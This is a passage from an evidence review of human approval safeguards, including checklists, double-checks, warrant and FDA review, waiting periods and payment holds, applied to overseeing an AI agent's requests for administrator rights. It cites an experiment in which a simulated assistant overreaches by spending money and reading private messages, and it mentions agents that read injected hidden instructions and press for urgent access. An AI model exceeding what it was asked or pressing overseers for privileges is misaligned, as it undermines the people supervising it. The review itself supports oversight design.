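Less experienced teams gained less. In *Simulation-based randomized trial of medical emergency cognitive aids*, Sellmann, Alchab and colleagues (2022) studied 80 teams of mostly junior doctors and gave half of them a folder of instructions adapted from the operating-room checklists. These teams first saw the folder just before the exercise. Over 240 simulated emergencies, the folder reduced the share of critical steps missed by nine percentage points. Teams with the folder did not use it in 41 of their 120 emergencies. When they used it and chose the right page, they missed 43% of the steps, compared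 with 60% for teams without a folder. That larger gap may overstate the folder's effect, since well-organised teams were perhaps more likely to open it.

In five emergencies, teams followed the wrong page and did worse than teams with no folder, mainly because they had misread the patient's heart rhythm early on. Using a rule written in advance still depends on someone recognising, under pressure, which situation they are in.

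*Impediments to and impact of checklists on performance of emergency interventions*, a trial in primary care, found that crisis checklists led teams to give enough glucose or glucagon sooner to a patient in a low-blood-sugar coma but had no other measurable effect. Many of the teams' difficulties were in using equipment, which takes practice that a checklist cannot provide. They used the adrenaline auto-injector incorrectly in 76% of cases, and in 10% of the cases that required oxygen, they had trouble connecting the tube and opening the flow.

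The crisis trials also didn't test whether procedures help people resist temptation. A surgical team wants to carry out every lifesaving step, though it may forget one, while a release team may want to break a rule it remembers. Psychologists have studied the second problem through if-then plans, which tie a response to a specific situation, such as "if the records are not ready by six, we keep the old version". In a 2006 meta-analysis of 94 tests, Peter Gollwitzer and Paschal Sheeran found that making such plans helped people reach their goals, with an average effect of 0.65 standard deviations, which is medium to large for psychology. A later meta-analysis of 642 tests by Sheeran, Gollwitzer and a colleague again found benefits, but the average effects ranged from about 0.27 to 0.66 depending on the outcome.

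These averages come largely from people pursuing their own goals, such as exercising or finishing an assignment. They made the plan themselves, want it to succeed and can drop it without asking anyone. At the billing company, one person may write the rule on Monday and another may have to follow it on Thursday while colleagues ask her not to. The research on if-then plans gives good reason to write rules with a definite trigger and response, but it provides little evidence on whether someone will follow a rule when a group of colleagues wants an exception.

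### Rules that put off the decision

People who wrote their own rules for an AI agent were less protected than people who were asked about every action. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* reports a preregistered experiment in which 113 Americans from outside the software industry supervised an imaginary assistant through a scripted day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages, went beyond what the user had requested.

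One group decided on every action. Another decided only on the ten actions that an AI reviewer had flagged, which included all seven cases of overreach. The third group first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something and reading private information.

| Who decided | Overreach blocked | Overreach approved when the software asked |
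|---|---|---|
| The user, every time | 60% | 40% |
| An AI reviewer, then the user | 54% | 46% |
| The user's own rules, then the user | 40% | 67% |

The 20-percentage-point gap between the rule-writers and the people who decided every time remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, but the gap between the rule-writers and the AI-reviewer group did not. The experimenter recruited extra people for the rule-writing group after random assignment had ended, but in the original randomised sample the gap between the rule-writers and the people who decided every time was slightly larger, at 25 points.

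Careless permissions explain little of the overreach that went ahead in the rule-writing group. Only 15 of the 148 overreaching actions ran under an "allow" rule. In the other 133, the user's rule was "ask", and the user approved the action when asked. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. If they had then approved 40% of the overreaching actions they were asked about, as people who decided every time did, they would have blocked about 61% of all overreach, slightly more than that group did.

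The experiment does not show why the rule-writers approved so much more. One guess is that people who have just set up rules feel they have already dealt with the risk, but the rule-writers reported feeling no more in control than the others, and everyone's ratings were high. The evidence that people's standards slipped is clearer. Before the simulated day began, participants said how they would want the assistant to handle some of the same actions. The rule-writers later faced 56 requests for overreach that they had said it should never carry out, and they approved 24.

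The 16 "never" rules worked as intended, blocking 31 overreaching actions without anyone having to refuse them in the moment, but they also blocked 11 actions that the task required. Private information was an easier case. There was no legitimate reason to read any that day, so a "never" rule would have blocked nothing legitimate. Ten of the 35 participants chose "never" and 23 chose "ask". Those 23 then received 46 requests to read bank transactions or private messages and approved 32 of them.

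This helps to explain why the crisis checklists did so much better. Experts wrote them without time pressure, for one recognisable emergency at a time, and each line names an action. The people supervising the assistant wrote four broad rules in about 11 minutes, without knowing which cases would come up. They reasonably kept their options open, but a rule that postpones the decision is not a pre-commitment. "Requests for administrator rights need approval" still leaves the billing company's engineer to decide at twenty to seven, whereas "No agent receives administrator rights in the last day before a release" would settle the question in advance, though sometimes wrongly.

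Narrower rules might reduce that drawback. The study suggests letting people turn a pattern in their own answers into a specific rule, such as allowing messages to one familiar recipient while still asking about new ones. It also suggests one-time exceptions for unusual cases. In a release week, these exceptions would need monitoring, because a "never" rule works like an "ask" rule if exceptions are easy to make.

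### Answering before the machine does

An approver can also wait and commit herself within seconds, by forming her own view before she sees the AI's. Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested this in *To Trust or to Think* (2021). They had 199 people recruited online choose healthier substitutes for ingredients in meals, with advice from a simulated AI. Some saw the advice and an explanation at once. Others had to give their own answer first, wait for the advice to appear, or click to request it. The researchers call these obstacles cognitive forcing.

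Participants who faced one of the obstacles followed wrong advice less often than those who saw the advice and explanation straight away, though they still followed some of it. The obstacles mainly helped people who enjoy effortful thinking. Participants also liked the obstacles less, and tended to give the worst ratings to the designs that worked best. If a company lets its approvers choose their own screen, they may therefore switch the protection off.

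Later work suggests that answering first makes people more independent but not necessarily more accurate. In *Who Goes First?* (2022), Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues asked 19 veterinary radiologists to read X-rays with AI help. Those who recorded a provisional answer before seeing the AI's were less likely to agree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong, and less likely to want a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with it. Such independence would add errors if the adviser were very reliable. It suits the engineer better, because the agent is arguing for its own request and she has to decide what it needs. She could write down which permission the failing step requires before she opens the agent's explanation.

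### Which results come from people short of time

The crisis trials tested professionals under realistic time pressure and provide the best experimental support for any of the four procedures. They support giving a trained team a rule for what to do in a situation it can recognise. They did not test whether the same team would follow a rule to stop.

The flight simulator also required quick reactions, since a gauge left its red zone after ten seconds whether or not anyone had responded. It was therefore a fairly direct test of a second approver under time pressure, and the second approver did poorly, at least when that person was a busy partner looking at the same display. None of these experiments tested having a second person work out the answer separately and then compare it with the first person's.

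The evidence for the other procedures applies to deadlines only by analogy. Waiting in the ultimatum games did not make anyone late, and the experiments with bribery games, a simulated assistant and meal choices had no release date to meet. Answering first is the most likely to work under real pressure, because Cao and colleagues' participants relied on the AI less when they had little time to reconsider an answer they had already given. The analogy is weakest for independent review, because a monitor in a bribery game already knows what a bribe looks like, whereas an outside reviewer of an access request first has to learn the case.

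## Field studies of second checks and outside review

Hospitals, courts, drug regulators and software companies have used second checks and outside review for decades. Studies of their everyday work show what reviewers do when checking is one of many duties, which short experiments cannot show. But researchers rarely control which cases get a review, so a difference in outcomes may come from the cases instead of the review.

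### Two signatures for one dose

Many hospitals require two nurses to check a high-risk medicine before one of them gives it to a patient. In an independent check, the second nurse reads the prescription and works out the dose without knowing the first nurse's answer, and then the two compare answers. In a primed check, the first nurse shares information that may influence the second, perhaps by holding up a syringe and asking whether 2.5 millilitres looks right. Both kinds of check leave two signatures on the record, but priming makes the nurses more likely to miss the same errors.

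In *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors*, Westbrook, Li and colleagues (2021) measured how often nurses did each kind of double check. Observers watched 298 nurses give 5,140 doses to 1,523 patients at an Australian children's hospital. A reviewer who did not know how the nurses had checked each dose then looked for errors by comparing the observers' notes with the patients' records. Hospital policy required an independent double check for 3,563 of the doses. Nurses did one for 36 of these (1%), a primed check for 92.5%, and an incomplete check or none for 6.5%. An auditor counting signatures would still have seen good compliance with the policy.

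These mandatory checks made little detectable difference. The odds of an error were 11% lower when nurses did a check, but the uncertainty range was from 35% lower to 21% higher, so a modest benefit is possible. The comparison depends on the 231 doses without a full check, and nurses do not skip checks at random. *Nurses' Adherence to Double-Checking* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 14 studies and found that nurses check less when they are busy and when they know the medicine well. Busy nurses probably make more errors and familiar medicines probably lead to fewer, so the comparison could be biased in either direction. The 36 independent checks are too few to show whether independent checking works.

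For the other 1,577 doses, a second check was optional, and nurses asked for one 26% of the time. The doses they had checked had significantly fewer errors. *Let me double check or maybe let me not*, a summary from Westbrook's research centre, PCHSS, gives the rates as 29 errors per 100 doses with an optional check and 37 without. A check took 6.4 minutes on average, so if the checks caused the whole difference, preventing one error took about 80 minutes of checking. A nurse who asks for a check may have a particular doubt for her colleague to settle, which would make the check more useful. But nurses were also more likely to ask when they were not multitasking, and they may have made fewer errors then even without a check.

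Other studies are inconclusive. A systematic review by Koyama and colleagues (2020) found 13 studies of double-checking and rated only three as good. In one, which covered 1,058 doses at a Finnish hospital, the odds of an error were less than half as high after a double check. Another reported only how often nurses followed the double-checking rule. The third was a simulation in which 43 pairs of nurses handled a medicine with a planted dose error. One in three pairs who had to double-check noticed the error, compared with 9% of the others, but the groups were small and gave different medicines. Nurses in the simulation also caught planted errors more often when they checked independently than when one primed the other, but none of the other 12 studies compared error rates for the two kinds of check.

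Koyama and colleagues found too little evidence that double-checking reduces errors. The Institute for Safe Medication Practices, an American patient-safety organisation, replied in *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn't Dissuade Providers From Using Them* that weak studies are no reason to give up the judicious use of independent checks. The institute has a point, since only three of the review's 13 studies reported whether and how they distinguished independent checks from primed ones.

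Measured error rates also depend on how researchers count errors. *Oncology nurses' beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications* describes an older trial in which the error rate was 2.12 per 1,000 medicines with double-checking and 2.98 with single-checking. That trial relied on patients' charts and incident reports. Westbrook's observers, who stood beside the nurses, found errors about a hundred times as often, although the patients and definitions differed. A company that looks for bad approvals only in incident reports may likewise miss most of them.

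Priming often begins as a way to satisfy a rule that the ward doesn't have the resources to follow fully. *Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety* reports observations of children's wards where two registered nurses had to sign for each medicine. Primed checks had developed because the wards lacked the staff and time for two full checks. Some nurses also thought that rechecking a familiar dose was pointless. One said of an unchanged prescription that "it was right on Wednesday, it's still right today".

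Nurses also tend to drop the part of the check that takes the most thought. Zhao and colleagues' review includes a British children's hospital where nurses double-checked 11 of 15 steps at least 90% of the time but independently checked the dose calculation only 30% of the time. The equivalent for the engineer at the billing company would be a colleague who confirms the agent's name, the server and the ticket number but never works out whether the failing step needs administrator rights.

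A second nurse has even less chance to help in an emergency. In *Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations*, 29 errors were still correctable when the nurses double-checked, and all 29 reached the simulated patient. In 14 of them, the nurses went over the incorrect step together without recognising the mistake, much as pairs of students in the flight simulator missed a gauge that both could see.

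### Three minutes for a search warrant

A second nurse usually works on the same ward as the first, but a judge who reviews a search warrant does not answer to the police. In the United States, an officer who wants to search a home normally submits a sworn statement called an affidavit. The judge decides whether it shows probable cause, roughly a reasonable basis for believing the search will find evidence of a crime.

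*Unwarranted Warrants* (de Figueiredo, Hashimoto and Thorley, 2025), the largest study of this process, analysed 33,465 electronic warrant applications that more than 3,200 officers in Utah filed between March 2017 and January 2020. The software recorded when each of nearly 120 judges and magistrates opened and decided an application. The reviewers approved over 93% of applications on first submission and over 98% eventually. The median review took three minutes, and one in ten took a minute or less.

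An average adult reads 238 words a minute, or about 700 words in three minutes. Judges probably read legal documents faster, and they can skip standard passages. Allowing for this, the researchers estimated that judges had skimmed or not finished at least half of the applications they approved. Electronic filing does not seem to have caused the haste, because a 1985 study of 84 warrant proceedings found a median time of two minutes and 12 seconds.

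These numbers are also consistent with a system that works. Probable cause is a low standard, affidavits are often short, and officers gain nothing from an application that a judge will refuse. If officers drop weak cases before filing, nearly all the applications that reach a judge deserve approval. Judges also sent back up to 7% of first submissions and later approved most of those, and some of the revisions may have supplied missing facts or narrowed a search.

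As with Claude Code's users, the approval rate alone cannot settle the question, but two other findings count against the favourable reading. Within a single district, some judges were 15 or 20 percentage points more likely to approve an application than their colleagues, and some took seven times as long. Unless they received very different applications, some judges must have been refusing good ones or approving bad ones. In a random sample of approved warrants, the researchers also found some that were unconstitutionally vague and others with important errors that the judge had missed. To estimate how often judges miss such problems, lawyers would have to grade a large sample of applications without knowing the judges' decisions.

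The study is also limited to one state and is missing a small share of sealed warrants. The Utah Judiciary told KSL NewsRadio that the article contained inaccuracies and that its methods had problems.

A judge deciding on a search warrant hears only from the police, however carefully she reads the application. In 2020, officers in Louisville shot Breonna Taylor dead in her home during a raid. The judge who approved the warrant had taken 12 minutes to sign five no-knock warrants, which let police enter without announcing themselves. Investigations later showed that officers had lied to get the warrant. Twelve minutes was very little time, but even an hour with the same affidavits might not have exposed the lie. A reviewer who sees only an AI agent's account of why it needs access has the same problem, whichever department she works in.

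Judges also have more reason to approve than to refuse. They deal with the same officers repeatedly, and de Figueiredo and colleagues suggest that they may consider how a refusal would affect the relationship. The person whose home would be searched has no chance to object beforehand. A wrong approval has few consequences for the judge, who is immune from claims for damages, and courts can admit evidence from an invalid warrant if the officers relied on it in good faith.

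### Drugs approved close to the deadline

Warrant reviews are hurried, but most have no fixed deadline to compare them against, whereas reviews of new drugs do. Experts at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) spend months on each application, and since 1992 the agency has collected fees from drug companies in return for promising quick decisions. By 2008 it aimed to decide on 90% of new drugs within ten months, or six months for priority drugs. According to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*, no law required the agency to meet these dates, and average review times fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001.

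Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008) examined whether deadline pressure at the FDA affected drug safety. They compared drugs approved shortly before the agency's review deadline with drugs approved at other times. In their original figures, 14% of the near-deadline drugs later had serious safety problems, compared with 3% of the others. The FDA said it could not reproduce the numbers.

Carpenter then admitted that he had missed four or five "black box" warnings, the most serious kind on an American drug label, but said that the FDA's records had also left out many. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* gives the corrected figures for 1993 to 2005. Of 88 drugs approved near the deadline, 15% later received a black box warning or left the market, compared with 5% of 226 others. The correction lowered the ratio of the two rates from nearly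 five to about three.

Those percentages amount to about 13 drugs in one group and 11 in the other. Chance alone would produce a gap this large less than 1% of the time, but if the researchers misclassified four of the 13 drugs that belonged in the other group, the gap would no longer be statistically significant. The two sides may also have defined "near the deadline" differently. Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed* reported that Douglas Throckmorton, a senior FDA official, said the vast majority of new drugs won approval at or just before the deadline, whereas only 28% counted as near it in the corrected data.

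A more basic difficulty is that hard cases take longer. If reviewers approve the clearly safe drugs early and argue about the doubtful ones until the last week, drugs approved near the deadline will have more problems even if nobody rushed. Later work suggests that this probably isn't the whole explanation. Carpenter and other colleagues (2012) again found more safety problems among drugs approved just before the deadline, and evidence from the FDA's advisory committees suggested that deadlines had cut into late deliberation. Cohen, Gurun and Li (2021) looked at dates that have little to do with how hard a drug is to review. They found that approvals in several countries surge in December, at the ends of months and before national holidays, and that drugs approved at those times later had more reported adverse effects.

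Research on judges is more divided. American federal courts publish a list of motions that each judge has left undecided for more than six months. De Figueiredo and colleagues found in 2020 that judges decided faster as the reporting date approached and appeared to make more mistakes. Jonathan Petkun also found faster decisions, but de Figueiredo and colleagues describe his results on mistakes as mixed.

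If the deadlines caused the whole difference in Carpenter's corrected data, they accounted for serious problems with about nine of the 88 drugs. The deadlines could still have done more good than harm, because patients also suffer while they wait for a useful drug, and the study did not count those losses.

The FDA's experience also shows that failing closed doesn't remove deadline pressure. A drug stays off the market if the agency misses its date, but the agency is still under pressure from its promise to decide on time and from the companies' fees, which in 2008 covered about half of the $680 million cost of reviewing new drugs. Similarly, an engineer whose software blocks unanswered requests may still feel pushed to approve them if her manager measures how quickly she answers.

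### Approval boards and colleagues who know the code

Software companies must choose between reviewers who are further from the work and reviewers who understand it better. Many require a change advisory board or a senior manager to approve changes to live systems. DORA, a research group at Google, surveyed almost 1,000 people who work with software for its *State of DevOps 2019* (2019). Respondents whose organisations required such outside approval reported slower delivery, and DORA found no evidence that a more formal process was associated with fewer failed changes.

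DORA's explanation is that slow approval leads teams to save up changes and release them in larger, riskier batches. Its data supported this, since more approvals were associated with larger, less frequent releases and higher failure rates. DORA's *Streamlining change approval* adds that people far removed from a change may not understand its implications.

The survey cannot show that boards cause these problems. Companies often add approvals after a run of failures, as DORA notes, so unstable systems may lead to boards. At a bank, old, fragile software may explain both strict approval and slow releases. The same people described their company's procedures and its results, so someone frustrated by the approval process may have described everything else more negatively.

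Part of the link with failures could come from how people count them. If each change has a 2% chance of causing a failure, a release with one change fails 2% of the time and a release with ten fails 18% of the time, even though the changes are no worse. Counting failures per release would therefore give a higher rate under the slower process. Large batches still make it harder to find which change caused a failure.

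A company may also want an approval board to prevent fraud or a single disastrous mistake, not just ordinary failures, and a survey of 1,000 people would hardly detect either. The finding is a good reason not to send every routine change to a distant committee, but it provides little evidence about rare requests that could expose every customer's records.

DORA recommends replacing boards with review by a colleague when a developer submits the code, backed by automated tests. This still separates the person who writes a change from the person who approves it, and the colleague can judge what the change will do. However, the colleague may be waiting for the same release. Automated tests are also less helpful for a privilege change, because they can show that the agent's next step works but not what else the agent will do with its new rights. DORA advises companies to identify high-risk changes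 early and give them extra scrutiny. It also recommends making the normal process fast enough for emergencies, which would give teams less reason to bypass it.

### What makes a second reviewer useful

Across these settings, a reviewer needs independence, time, knowledge of the matter and some visible consequence for a wrong approval. Each arrangement meets some of these conditions better than others.

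| Reviewer | Independence | Time | Knowledge | Cost of a wrong yes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second nurse | Usually hears the first nurse's answer | Minutes, with interruptions | High | Possible harm to a patient, with shared responsibility |
| Judge | Outside the police, but hears only their side | Three minutes (median) | Limited to the affidavit | Very low |
| FDA reviewer | Outside the company, but the agency depends partly on fees | Months, up to a target date | High | Public, but often years later |
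| Change board | Outside the team | Often a long queue but little time per change | Often low | Varies |
| Colleague on the team | Often shares the deadline | Set by the team | High | Has to help repair the damage |

None of the studies changed one condition while holding the others constant, so they cannot show which condition matters most. The FDA's reviewers come closest to meeting all four conditions, and their decisions still seem to have been worse near deadlines. Nurses know the work and can see the patient, but they usually lose the benefit of a second opinion by sharing the answer before the second check.

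The nurses and judges also show that independence has two parts, the reviewer's position and the reviewer's evidence. A judge has an independent position but no independent evidence. A second nurse could easily get independent evidence by reading the prescription without the first nurse. For an access request, independent evidence is often easier to arrange than an independent position, because the second engineer only has to form her own view before she opens the agent's request. It also helps if she works for another team, provided she can read a database log. NASA's independent technical authority is one attempt to combine outside status with engineering knowledge.

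Whether there is time for a second check depends as much on staffing as on the rule requiring it. Of 48 British children's nurses in a survey that Zhao and colleagues include, 40 said staff shortages and heavy workloads got in the way of double-checking, and 31 said they sometimes had no second nurse to ask. A company that requires a second approver at 6:40 p.m. therefore has to have one on duty then. It also has to limit the time she spends on checks, because forty requests would take more than four hours if she spent as long on each as the Australian nurses spent on a double check.

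The harm from a wrong approval is the easiest condition to overlook, because it may appear late or fall on someone else. A week after each approval, the company could have someone check what the agent did with its new rights and send the result to both approvers by name, along with any refusals that proved unnecessary.

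## Field studies of waiting periods and limits set in advance

A second reviewer helps only if she pays attention. Waiting periods and limits set in advance rely less on attention, because a clock can enforce a wait and an instrument can show that someone has crossed a limit. Governments have made gun buyers wait and given shoppers time to cancel. Airlines and hospitals have set conditions that flight crews and surgical teams must meet before they continue. How well these rules work seems to depend largely on how easily people can bypass them.

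### A few days before collecting a gun

Most American states have at some time made people wait, typically two to seven days, to collect a handgun after buying it, in the hope that anger or a suicidal impulse will pass. Luca, Malhotra and Poliquin (2017), in *Handgun Waiting Periods Reduce Gun Deaths*, listed every change in these laws from 1970 to 2014. They compared the change in gun deaths in states that adopted a wait with the change over the same years in other states. By this comparison, waits reduced gun homicides by about 17% and gun suicides by 7% to 11%. Homicides by other means did not change significantly, so would-be killers do not seem to have switched weapons.

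States choose when to pass waiting-period laws, and they may do so when other influences on violence are also changing. Luca and colleagues therefore studied the Brady Act, a federal law that took effect in February 1994. It required background checks on handguns sold by licensed dealers and, until November 1998, a five-day wait to allow time for the check. The act imposed new waits on 19 states that had not chosen them, and the researchers again estimated a 17% fall in gun homicides.

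The agreement between the two estimates is weaker evidence than it seems. All 19 states gained a background check along with the waiting period, so the researchers used states that gained only the check to separate the two effects. Without that adjustment, the estimated fall was about 10% and could easily have been due to chance. The suicide result also depends on the model. When the researchers added a long-run trend for each state to their fullest model, the effect on gun suicides nearly disappeared, while gun homicides still fell by about 12%.

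Edwards, Nesson and colleagues, in *Looking Down the Barrel of a Loaded Gun*, found nearly the opposite. They studied waits and permit requirements between 1990 and 2013 and estimated that purchase delays reduced firearm suicides by about 3% but had no significant effect on homicides. They had reason to expect little effect on homicides, since most criminals report getting their guns through theft, friends, relatives or private sales. Koenig and Schindler (2023), however, in *Impulse Purchases, Gun Ownership, and Homicides*, studied a six-month surge in demand for guns in 2012 and 2013. Handgun sales rose less in states with purchase delays, and homicide rates there were about 2% lower by comparison.

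Later studies mostly support an effect on suicide but disagree about its size. Hadah, Compta and Saffouri (2026), in *The Effects of Waiting Periods on Firearm Suicides in the U.S.*, used county records from 1959 to 2019 and estimated that waiting periods reduced firearm suicides by 12%, and by more with each extra day of waiting. Some of their other figures are hard to believe. They report 0.92 fewer firearm suicides per 100,000 people overall but 14.4 fewer per 100,000 white people. Most Americans are white, so a fall that large should have lowered the overall rate much more. After states repealed their waits, suicides without a gun rose by 12.6% and firearm suicides by only 4.5%, which suggests that something else was changing in those states.

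Wisconsin repealed its 48-hour waiting period for handgun purchases in June 2015. Powell (2026) estimated in *Imperfect Synthetic Controls* that the repeal raised handgun suicides by about 30% (p = 0.046). Wisconsin's rate was already rising before the repeal, and no weighted average of other states matched it well. About 90% of the estimate therefore comes from comparing other states, mainly Iowa and Indiana, with weighted averages that included Wisconsin. The result is better evidence that handgun suicides rose than that they rose by 30%.

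The research organisation RAND reported moderate evidence in *Growing Evidence About the Effects of Gun Policies Provides Needed Information* (2020) that waiting periods reduce firearm suicides and total homicides. The fifth edition of its review (RAND, 2026) covers 207 studies. Napoletano (2026) reports in *What 30 years of US gun policy research actually reveals* that both ratings are still moderate, but that the evidence on firearm homicides is only limited. This is odd, because a gun law should affect firearm homicides first. The safest conclusion seems to be that waiting periods modestly reduce firearm suicides.

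A wait can work in this way because the impulse passes by itself, but the pressure of a nine o'clock release remains. An hour's wait would therefore do little for the engineer at the billing company if nobody examined anything during it.

### Ways round the wait

A waiting period also does less if people can avoid it by traveling a short distance. Arnold and Priestley (2025), in *Do Gun‐Purchase Waiting Periods Save Lives?*, found that waiting periods reduced firearm suicides by about 5% between 1991 and 2019. Counties within 50 miles of a state without a waiting period had no statistically significant reduction, and the more distant counties accounted for the overall fall. The obvious explanation is that people near the border can buy a gun in the neighboring state.

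Some laws include exceptions. Florida, for example, waives its waiting period for people with a permit to carry a gun (Guns & Ammo, 2020). A permit may be good evidence that someone has no criminal record, but it is little evidence of whether that person is currently in despair. An exemption for trusted engineers would have a similar weakness, because deadlines affect them too.

A waiting period can also end before the check it was meant to allow is finished. Federal background checks usually take minutes, but some take days. *Firearm injury hospitalizations and handgun purchaser licensing laws* explains that if a check is unfinished after three business days, the sale can go ahead by default. Giffords, a group that campaigns for stricter gun laws, puts the number of ineligible people who get guns this way at more than 3,500 a year. The cases that run out of time may well be the ones with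 complicated records, which most need a full check.

### A right that buyers have to use

Unlike waiting periods for guns, consumer law gives buyers time to think after they have agreed to a purchase. Americans can cancel many contracts within three days, including most door-to-door sales and many home improvement contracts. The purpose is to let the effect of a hard sell wear off, but the contract stands unless the buyer cancels it.

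In 1968 the US House of Representatives adopted an amendment creating a waiting period for loans secured on the borrower's home. Lenders would have had to give borrowers the details of the loan three days before the deal. Negotiators from the House and Senate changed this into a right to cancel in the three days afterwards, without explaining why. The waiting period would have given a borrower time to think before committing herself, whereas to use the right to cancel she has to notice it, decide that she made a mistake and tell the lender.

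Few buyers use their right to cancel a purchase during a cooling-off period. For *Written Notice of Cooling-Off Periods* (Sovern, 2014), research assistants called 1,875 businesses in 2010, and 200, mostly home improvement contractors, agreed to answer questions. Of the 155 that gave customers written notice of the right to cancel, 35% said that buyers never used it and another 29% said that fewer than 1% did. The response rate was low and the businesses relied on memory, but older surveys also found that few buyers cancel. A 1981 survey of more than 1,400 consumers found nobody who had used the federal right to cancel a door-to-door sale.

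The right to cancel may be useful even if buyers rarely use it. In the 1981 survey, only 28 buyers were less than very satisfied, and about 82% of buyers received their goods after the three days had passed, too late to cancel. Sovern also suggested, in an interview for Marketplace's *Cooling off periods give consumers certain rights to change their mind* (2024), that sellers may offer better deals because buyers can back out. These surveys counted cancellations, whereas the gun studies counted deaths. Handgun waits might have looked just as ineffective if researchers had judged them by how many buyers never collected their guns.

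Still, the surveys suggest that many buyers do not use their right to cancel because nobody draws attention to it. Among sellers who never mentioned it aloud, 53% said that buyers never cancelled, compared with 27% of those who did mention it. Sellers who bring it up may differ in other ways, but some sellers kept quiet deliberately. One contractor avoided the subject because "psychologically you may induce a cancellation". Although the law was meant to counter pressure from sellers, another told customers that they could give up the right and have the work start immediately.

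Similarly, Harrison reports in *Cooling-off periods for consumers don't work* that customers in Australian research who had a cooling-off period did not change their minds, even when they would have considered the alternative better. About 30% responded only when the seller contacted them to ask whether they still wanted to opt in.

The billing company could copy any of these designs. It could give the agent administrator rights immediately and let the engineer withdraw them within an hour, but she would probably leave them in place, as most online players of the ultimatum game stood by their first answer a day later. It could instead wait an hour before granting the rights, which requires nothing from her. If the agent has to start at once, the rights could expire after an hour unless she approves them again, so the access would end if she forgot about them.

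### Holding a suspicious payment

Some deadlines are made up. In a common fraud, a caller pretending to be from a bank tells a customer that thieves are emptying her account and that she must move her money to a "safe" account now. The urgency keeps her from ringing her bank or asking a relative. A delay hinders this caller much more than it inconveniences an honest person paying a builder.

British payments normally have to arrive by the end of the next working day. Under the Payment Services (Amendment) Regulations 2024, in force since 30 October of that year, a bank may take up to 72 hours longer if it has reasonable grounds to suspect that someone is deceiving the customer. It can use the time to contact the customer or the police. It must tell the customer about the delay and the reason for it, and cover any resulting interest or charges.

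The bank holds only suspicious payments, which causes much less disruption than delaying everyone's. Suspicious payments are more likely to be harmful, but delaying one is no more disruptive than delaying any other payment. The bank also decides when the hold ends, so the caller gains nothing by persuading the customer to ask for an exception. But fraudsters often coach their victims to lie to the bank, so asking the customer again may achieve little. The bank therefore has to check something the caller does not control, such as the history of the receiving account.

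No evaluation of the holds appears to have been published. Their effect would be hard to isolate because, in the same month, British banks became liable to reimburse most victims of this kind of fraud, which gave them another strong reason to stop it. The case for the holds is based on how the fraud works and on the reasonable guess that some victims will realise what is happening once they are off the phone.

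When an AI agent says it needs administrator rights immediately but doesn't explain why, the engineer can treat the urgency as a reason to check, especially if the agent has been reading outside text that could contain hidden instructions. The agent may not be deceiving anyone, and if the deadline is real, a call to the release manager will usually confirm it.

### Landing from an unstable approach

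Pilots must apply a limit set in advance as they come in to land, often with the runway in sight. An approach is stable when the aircraft is on the right path, at the right speed and rate of descent, with its wheels and flaps set for landing. Airlines commonly require a stable approach by 1,000 feet above the airport in cloud and by 500 feet in clear weather. Otherwise, the crew must go around, which means climbing away and trying again. The rule is very clear because pilots can read most of the numbers it depends on from their instruments.

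Crews rarely follow the rule to go around when an approach is unstable. The Flight Safety Foundation reported in its *Go-Around Decision-Making and Execution Project* (2017) that only about 3% of unstable approaches ended in a go-around. Roughly 4% of approaches are unstable, so a thousand flights would include about 40 unstable approaches, and crews would abandon about one of them.

The foundation's project included a survey of pilots about approaches they had continued or abandoned. Those who continued often thought that the limits were stricter than safety required and that they could correct the aircraft in time. They also expected little disapproval from their company, and many airlines did little to enforce the rule.

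These pilots have a good argument. Suppose a million flights include 40,000 unstable approaches and two accidents of any kind. Even if both accidents followed unstable approaches, the other 39,998 unstable approaches ended without an accident. Going around is also risky. About one in ten go-around reports described a potentially hazardous outcome, such as exceeding the aircraft's limits or running short of fuel, although crews are probably more likely to report eventful go-arounds than routine ones.

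But at these rates, pilots cannot judge the limit from their own experience. A pilot who flew 400 approaches a year would have about 16 unstable ones. If she continued every time, she could expect an accident about once in 1,250 years. Every safe landing would seem to confirm that the rule was too strict, whether or not it was. The foundation, which had data from many airlines, estimated that going around could have prevented 83% of the accidents in which an aircraft ran off the runway. The true figure is probably lower, because the estimate benefits from hindsight and assumes that the go-around would have gone well.

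A limit that crews ignore 97% of the time protects very few flights, and crews may come to treat other limits as optional too. The foundation recommended firmer enforcement and criteria that pilots would find realistic. Managers will find a limit hard to enforce if their own experienced pilots consider it arbitrary.

### A checklist by order

Unlike the crisis checklists that teams used in simulated emergencies, the World Health Organization's surgical checklist sets conditions for every operation. The team goes through its 19 items at three pauses: before anaesthesia, before the first cut and before the patient leaves the operating room. At the second pause, for example, the team confirms who the patient is, what the operation is and where they will cut.

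Haynes, Weiser and colleagues (2009), in *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality*, tested a checklist at eight hospitals in eight countries. Before the hospitals introduced it, 1.5% of 3,733 patients died and 11% had complications. Afterwards, 0.8% of 3,955 patients died and 7% had complications. The study had no control group, so any other improvements in care over those months could have contributed to the declines. The researchers also helped each hospital introduce the checklist, and a government order does not provide that help.

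From July 2010, Ontario required hospitals to report publicly how often they used a surgical checklist. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) compared the three months before adoption with the three months after at 101 hospitals, covering more than 200,000 operations. The adjusted death rate went from 0.71% to 0.65% and the complication rate from 3.86% to 3.82%. Neither change was statistically significant. The uncertainty range for the odds of death ran from 20% lower to 3% higher, so the checklists may have modestly reduced deaths, but by much less than the halving in the first trial.

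Lucian Leape, a leading researcher on patient safety, argued in an editorial, *The Checklist Conundrum* (2014), that the hospitals had probably not really used the checklist, although they reported using it in nearly every operation. Ticking a box is much easier than getting a surgeon to stop and talk, and three months is a short time to change how a team works. This explanation is plausible but risky, because if every failure is attributed to hospitals not using the checklist, no result could count against the checklist itself.

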